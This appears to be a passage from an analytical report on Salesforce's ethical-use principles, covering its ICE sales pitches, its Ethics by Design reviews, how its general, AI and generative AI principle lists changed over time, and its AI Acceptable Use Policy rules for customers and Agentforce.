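PRI's *AI-Related Human Rights Risks at Salesforce.com, inc* records a shareholder proposal asking the board for a public report on whether Salesforce's development, marketing and deployment of AI match its human rights commitments. The proposers complained that Salesforce publishes no audits or impact assessments. The proposal did not come to a vote at the 2026 annual meeting, where the only shareholder proposal was about voting rules for directors, according to Quartr's *Salesforce (CRM) AGM 2026 summary* (2026).

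### Was the pitch a breach of the principles?

The tip-line presentation is the better evidence for a breach. Software that sorts tips from the public helps agents decide whom to investigate, so an innocent person could be arrested because of how the software ranked a neighbour's accusation. This is direct use on almost any reading. Salesforce also can't claim that it didn't know a customer's plans, because its own staff proposed the idea.

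The recruitment offer is less clear, because Benioff's 2018 argument would excuse it. But the memo offered to help nearly triple the agency's workforce quickly, so the product was meant to produce a large increase in enforcement. Salesforce's Acceptable Use Policy also forbids companies to use its services to run private, for-profit prisons or detention centres in the United States. The definition includes people held for an administrative proceeding, which would cover many immigration detainees. A contractor therefore can't use Salesforce's software to manage such a centre, but the agency that sends people there may use it to hire the officers who arrest them.

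On the other hand, nobody has shown that ICE bought either of the services pitched to it, let alone harmed anyone with them. Enforcing immigration law is lawful, and someone can believe that ICE often does it badly without thinking that every tool it buys violates human rights. Like any customer, ICE would have to follow the Acceptable Use Policy, which forbids using the services to violate other people's rights or to support discriminatory causes. The July 2025 version, which predates the memo by seven weeks, contains no clause against serving immigration agencies.

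The framework's other questions also give Salesforce some defense. The agency could turn to Microsoft or Palantir, so a refusal might change little. But industry practice had become less one-sided by February 2026. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) reports that staff at Google and Palantir made similar complaints, and that the French technology company Capgemini decided to sell an American subsidiary that had an ICE contract.

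The defence is weakest where it relies on the contract, because a ban on violating people's rights helps only if Salesforce finds out about a violation and is willing to act against its biggest customer. The recruitment memo probably did not breach the wording of the principles, because "direct use" is narrow enough to exclude it. The tip-line idea comes much closer to a breach. If ICE had bought it and Salesforce had added no strong safeguards, the company could hardly have claimed to follow its human rights principle.

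## How the principles shaped products and gave way to AI-specific rules

The Office also tries to influence products while teams are still designing them, an approach it calls Ethics by Design. Salesforce can enforce a rule for customers only if it learns that someone has broken it, but a safeguard in the software works even when Salesforce is unaware of a violation. In Salesforce's 2020 article, Rob Katz, a senior director in the Office, said that teams "apply the ethical use principles" when they design, develop and deliver products. The principles contain little that an engineer could act on directly, so the Office gave teams a procedure to go with them.

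### Ethics by Design as a procedure

The procedure starts with grading the risk. Emily Witt, the researcher who helped write the 2018 letter, said the Office wanted to give teams a tool for judging how risky a feature was, so they could hold it back until they had changed it. She was describing an aim, and the article gives no risk scale or cut-off.

Teams also hold a workshop called consequence scanning, a method that Salesforce adapted from the British think tank Doteveryone. Staff from product, engineering, research and design meet before launch to discuss three questions:

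1. What consequences, intended and unintended, will this product or feature have?
2. Which of the good ones should the team focus on?
3. Which ones should it mitigate?

They then plan for the risks they have found. Suppose a team is building a feature that predicts which patients will miss a clinic appointment. The intended consequence is that the clinic phones those patients the day before. An unintended consequence is that the clinic double-books their slots, so people who already struggle to get there also wait the longest. The team might keep the reminder calls and hide the prediction from the staff who book appointments.

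Salesforce published its version of the workshop in 2021 as the Build with Intention toolkit. According to the World Economic Forum, the toolkit's prompts cover protecting data, considering all populations, reducing bias and upholding human dignity, increasing access, and preventing harm and misuse. These prompts recognisably reflect the principles of privacy, human rights, inclusion and safety, but none obviously corresponds to honesty. Salesforce doesn't draw this comparison itself.

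The procedure ends with a review by the Office. In 2022 this seems to have been partly voluntary, because the Office only suggested that product teams make submitting a product for review one of their goals. Salesforce (2025) describes a firmer process for AI in its first *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report*. Product teams answer questions, and the Office scores the answers to decide which products need a closer look. Reviewers then assess each risk with and without the proposed safeguards. They file ethical problems as bugs in the same system that engineers use for security faults. Each bug has a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved bug can delay or block a launch.

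That is a real power if the Office uses it. *Trust in the Era of Agents*, Salesforce's May 2026 announcement of the second impact report, reports that in its 2026 fiscal year the company reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing AI capabilities before deployment. The announcement doesn't include how many the Office delayed or stopped, which would be a better measure of its influence.

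One published review of an AI agent that emails potential buyers shows how a product can go ahead with a problem only partly solved. The reviewers worried that the agent would send emails no manager had seen, so Salesforce added a default delay to let managers check each batch. But it stored the messages in each buyer's record, which made it hard to see what the agent was doing overall. The dashboards meant to fix this were still in development when Salesforce described the feature as working by email.

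### Three features and the principles they serve

Einstein, Salesforce's brand for its earlier AI features, can warn a customer that a field such as ZIP code may stand in for race. Many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so addresses can give a model much of the same information even if its data doesn't include race. The customer can still use the field after the warning. This is defensible because ZIP codes also have harmless uses, such as predicting delivery times, but a customer may keep the field just because it makes the model more accurate.

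Salesforce presents the warning on its training page as an example of Ethics by Design, without naming the Guiding Principle it serves. The "equal" protections in the human rights principle fit better than the inclusion principle, which is about access to technology, because a person refused a loan over her address isn't trying to use the software. Either link is an inference. In its account of its earlier AI principles, which are a separate list, Salesforce explicitly puts flagging such stand-in variables under "responsible".

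For Education Cloud, its product for schools and universities, Salesforce built a control that lets students choose which personal information to disclose to different instructors or administrators. A student could tell a disability adviser about her epilepsy without telling her chemistry lecturer. Salesforce itself loosely connects the control to its principles in the 2020 article, which says students get tailored support "while maintaining privacy" and credits design "with an inclusive lens". The control goes further than the privacy principle, which promises tools to customers, because it gives students some of the choice over their own data.

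Work.com, a set of tools for reopening workplaces during the COVID-19 pandemic, handled employees' health information. Katz said that, to protect privacy, his team had "partitioned sensitive data" so that only people who needed the information could see it. He said the team had also designed safeguards against using the platform to discriminate by race, gender or disability. But on the training page, Salesforce "strongly recommend[s]" separating health information from other data, which suggests that customers had to do at least some of the work of keeping managers from seeing who had been ill.

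### Why the Office wrote narrower principles

The Work.com teams supplemented the five Guiding Principles with their own list for the pandemic: protect human rights and equality, honour transparency, minimise data collection and keep personal data secure. A designer following "minimise data collection" would delete an unnecessary question from a health form, which the general privacy principle, with its promise to push the frontier of best practice, doesn't clearly require.

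By 2022 the Office had written such lists for several kinds of product, and the World Economic Forum collected them in a table. The list for vaccine management includes human rights and equity, and privacy and autonomy, which suit software that helps decide who gets an appointment and what the provider records about them. Marketing teams got instructions to collect and use personal information appropriately and transparently, remember that consumers want control, and offer a clear benefit in exchange for data. These instructions came out of a summit the Office held for marketers and consumers to compare their views of what makes marketing effective.

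The Forum explains that narrower principles can guide action better in particular cases. The marketing list supports this. A retailer planning to ask shoppers for their birthdays can check whether the shoppers get anything in return. If the principle were only "privacy", the retailer and its critics would be left arguing about what the word requires.

The table's AI principles are responsibility, accountability, transparency, empowerment and inclusivity. They did not grow out of the Guiding Principles. Salesforce began its AI ethics work in 2016, before the Office existed, and started drafting its AI principles in 2018, the same year as the general ones. The company spent a year collecting comments from engineers, lawyers, marketers and others. Executives, including Benioff and his then co-chief executive, Keith Block, approved the result. The list was in use by September 2020, when *Model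 Cards for AI Model Transparency* (Schlesinger, 2020) named the same five qualities.

### Three lists compared

In early 2023, soon after generative AI reached the public, Salesforce added five guidelines for systems that produce text, code or images. *Generative AI*, the Salesforce post that sets them out, says they build on the company's earlier AI principles but doesn't mention the Guiding Principles. The table compares the lists by subject, using the original wording of the Guiding Principles.

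| Subject | Guiding Principles | Earlier AI principles | 2023 generative AI guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Named, and first in the list | Part of "responsible" | Not mentioned |
| Privacy | Named: tools for customers to protect people's data | Part of "responsible" | Part of safety: personal information in training data |
| Harm | Safety: direct harm from use of the technology | Part of "responsible" and "accountable" | Safety: bias, toxic language and other harmful output |
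| Honesty or transparency | Honesty: opposes knowingly spreading disinformation | Transparent: customers can see why the AI made a recommendation | Honesty: where data came from, consent to use it, and disclosure of AI content |
| Inclusion | Equal access to technology | Inclusive: the values of everyone affected | Part of empowerment: making solutions accessible to all |
| Human judgement | Not mentioned | Empowering: AI helps people make better decisions | Empowerment: a balance between automation and human judgement |
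| Accuracy | Not mentioned | Scientific standards, under "responsible" | Named |
| Outside feedback | Not mentioned | Accountable | Not mentioned |
| Environment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Sustainability |

Only two principles, safety and honesty, appear by name in both the Guiding Principles and the 2023 guidelines, and both changed meaning. Safety originally concerned what happens to people when someone uses the technology, but in the 2023 guidelines it mostly concerns what a model produces, such as a slur in a customer-service reply.

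The loss of human rights as a named item matters more. In the short version of the earlier AI principles in Salesforce's *Ethical AI Maturity Model* (2024), "responsible" still begins with safeguarding human rights. The 2023 guidelines are about whether a system works properly, and a system can work properly for a customer with bad intentions. For example, a government could use AI to sort and summarize tips about dissidents. The summaries could be accurate, labeled, and free of abusive language, an officer could make every decision, and the model could be small to save electricity. The software would meet most of the guidelines and still help the government arrest people for their opinions.

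Salesforce could answer that the guidelines are for engineers and that it deals with customers' conduct elsewhere. It still has a Human Rights Policy, and a committee of executives meets quarterly to oversee its human rights programme. That answer is fair if someone applies those commitments to AI products before they reach such a customer.

### From honesty to transparency

The 2023 guidelines later changed the Guiding Principles themselves. In an April 2026 copy of the Office's training page, transparency has replaced honesty. Salesforce now promises there that its models and features will respect data provenance (where data came from and on what terms) and will be "grounded in your data whenever possible". It adds that it must "be transparent that an AI has created content when it is autonomously delivered". That wording almost certainly comes from the generative AI guidelines, because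 TechRepublic quoted the identical sentence under the heading of honesty when it covered them.

Salesforce has used the names "honesty" and "transparency" loosely. Later in 2023, it listed the guideline as transparency. Its February 2025 impact report listed honesty among the principles for AI agents and transparency among the Guiding Principles, two pages apart, with much the same content under both.

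Salesforce revised the Guiding Principles at some point between September 2022, when the World Economic Forum's case study still listed honesty, and February 2025, by which time the impact report listed transparency. The revision presumably came after Salesforce wrote the 2023 guidelines. In February 2025, Salesforce's Korean site still showed a copy of the training page with honesty in the original wording. That site may have been out of date, so the two stored copies of the page show only that the English version had changed by April 2026.

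The new transparency principle mostly concerns Salesforce's own models and the labels on what they write, while the earlier honesty principle was about customers who lie. Transparency is easier to apply, since nobody has to find out what a customer believed, but it covers different conduct. A company that used Salesforce to send thousands of people a health scare it knew was false, with a note that AI had written it, would have violated the honesty principle but could comply with the transparency principle. Contract terms cover some of the conduct that the transparency principle leaves out, including through a ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make informed decisions.

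On its training page, Salesforce still credits employees with choosing the Guiding Principles. But the 2018 survey produced honesty as a principle, and no published account mentions a second vote.

### The AI Acceptable Use Policy

Salesforce published separate customer rules for AI on 23 August 2023. In the announcement, Salesforce (2023) said it wanted to match industry standards, protect customers and meet the expectations of partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It had consulted partners, industry leaders, developers and a subcommittee of the Council. The announcement mentions the generative AI guidelines but not the Guiding Principles. In the 2025 impact report, however, Salesforce says its policy staff check AI uses against the Guiding Principles. Both accounts may be true, but a company that resells access to other firms' models has to follow those firms' terms whatever its own principles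 are.

Salesforce's AI rules, last updated on 5 August 2025, cover all its AI services and the outside products that connect to them (Salesforce, 2025). Breaking the rules is a material breach of contract. Customers may not use AI to make decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects" unless a human makes the final decision and considers something besides the AI's recommendation. They must also be open about the AI's role and give the people affected a right to an explanation.

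For example, a housing association could have Einstein score applicants for a flat, but an officer would have to make the choice, consider more than the score and be ready to explain to a rejected family how the score affected the decision. The rule's effectiveness depends on the officer's attention, because someone who glances at each file for ten seconds before accepting the recommendation might still technically comply. Salesforce bans the use of AI in payday lending decisions, even if a human makes the final decision.

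Customers also may not use AI to predict or categorise people by protected characteristics, such as religion, health and trade union membership. The hypothetical warehouse company that kept a list of union members would break this rule if it asked the software to guess who else had joined. Other clauses prohibit individual legal or financial advice without a qualified reviewer, and the use of generative AI for weapons development or public political campaigns. The policy now also includes the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with a bot, except when there is a human in the loop.

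European law explains much of the policy's text. The phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" closely resembles one in the EU's data protection regulation. The bans on social scoring, on predicting crime from personality alone and on reading emotions at work or school resemble prohibitions in the EU's AI Act. Salesforce acknowledges that it wrote the policy partly to fit applicable regulations. The payday lending clause is better evidence of an ethical choice, because neither EU law singles out payday loans.

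### Facial recognition and high-risk uses

Salesforce says it decided in 2017 not to develop facial recognition, after weighing its accuracy, bias and effect on privacy. The impact report presents the decision as a case study of the company's ethical use policy, but the Guiding Principles cannot have been the reason, because they did not exist until 2018. Salesforce later barred customers from using Einstein Vision, its image-analysis product, for any biometric identification. TechRepublic's *Salesforce Releases AI Acceptable Use Policy* lists biometric identification among the uses banned in 2023.

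The August 2025 text is harder to follow because it is unclear how two of its clauses fit together. One forbids customers to submit images, video or audio for creating or analysing biometric identifiers such as face prints. The other bans real-time biometric recognition in public places for law enforcement "unless an exception is expressly permitted by applicable law", for instance to find a missing person. If the first clause is absolute, it prohibits most of what the exception in the second would allow.

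In a 2025 report to the OECD, Salesforce said that its policy ruled out generative AI for high-risk uses that could cause death or serious injury, including warfare and running critical infrastructure. The August 2025 version of the policy contains no such clause, though it bans weapons development and makes each customer responsible for determining whether its own use is safe. Salesforce may have removed the clause that year, or the report may have described an older version.

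### Guidance for Agentforce

Mistakes matter more with Agentforce because an AI agent can act as well as write. A May 2026 Salesforce training lesson applies the 2023 principles to Agentforce under the same names: accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability. For accuracy, the software sorts each request into a topic with its own instructions and permitted actions, so that an agent handling parcel deliveries doesn't change someone's bank details. Under empowerment, people keep the high-risk decisions and agents do the routine work.

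The Office also tests agents before release. Salesforce's *Diverse and Ethical Product Testing* (2024) describes asking employees from varied backgrounds to invent characters, such as an Indian teacher who switches between English and Hindi, and to talk to Agentforce in character. The employees found that Agentforce responded inconsistently to different English dialects and to what users disclosed about their identity, and Salesforce says it changed the responses. This testing is closer to what most people mean by inclusion than the Guiding Principle about access is.

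Privacy is a weaker area. Salesforce can replace personal details with placeholders before some AI features send a prompt to an outside company's model, but this protection is off for agents, according to a footnote in the 2025 impact report. Salesforce relies instead on access controls and on contracts that forbid its model suppliers from keeping the data or training on it.

### Which list governs in 2026

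Salesforce's current principles for AI products are the ones it wrote for agents. On the Office's page, as archived on 22 November 2026, Salesforce lists "Principles for trusted agentic AI" and says they guide how it builds and deploys the technology. They expand on the 2023 guidelines and replace the heading "honesty" with "transparency". The page does not include the five Guiding Principles. The shift to AI-specific rules was under way a year earlier, when Salesforce used the same page to present its generative AI guidelines.

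Salesforce has added lists of principles more readily than it has retired them, and it has not withdrawn the Guiding Principles. It still teaches them on the April 2026 training page, where it says they guide its work "every day", and the 2025 impact report describes their specific role in deciding what customers may do. They probably still have that role, but the Office no longer presents them to visitors. The earlier AI principles are also still available. ConductAtlas' *Salesforce Trusted AI Principles*, an archive entry, records a successful capture of their page on 21 October 2026.

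None of these lists governs customers directly. In an April 2026 guide to its AI materials, Salesforce (2026) classes the Office's page, the impact report and the Agentforce training as "Informational Resources", separate from contract documentation. Customers have to read the two acceptable use policies to find out what they may do with an agent.
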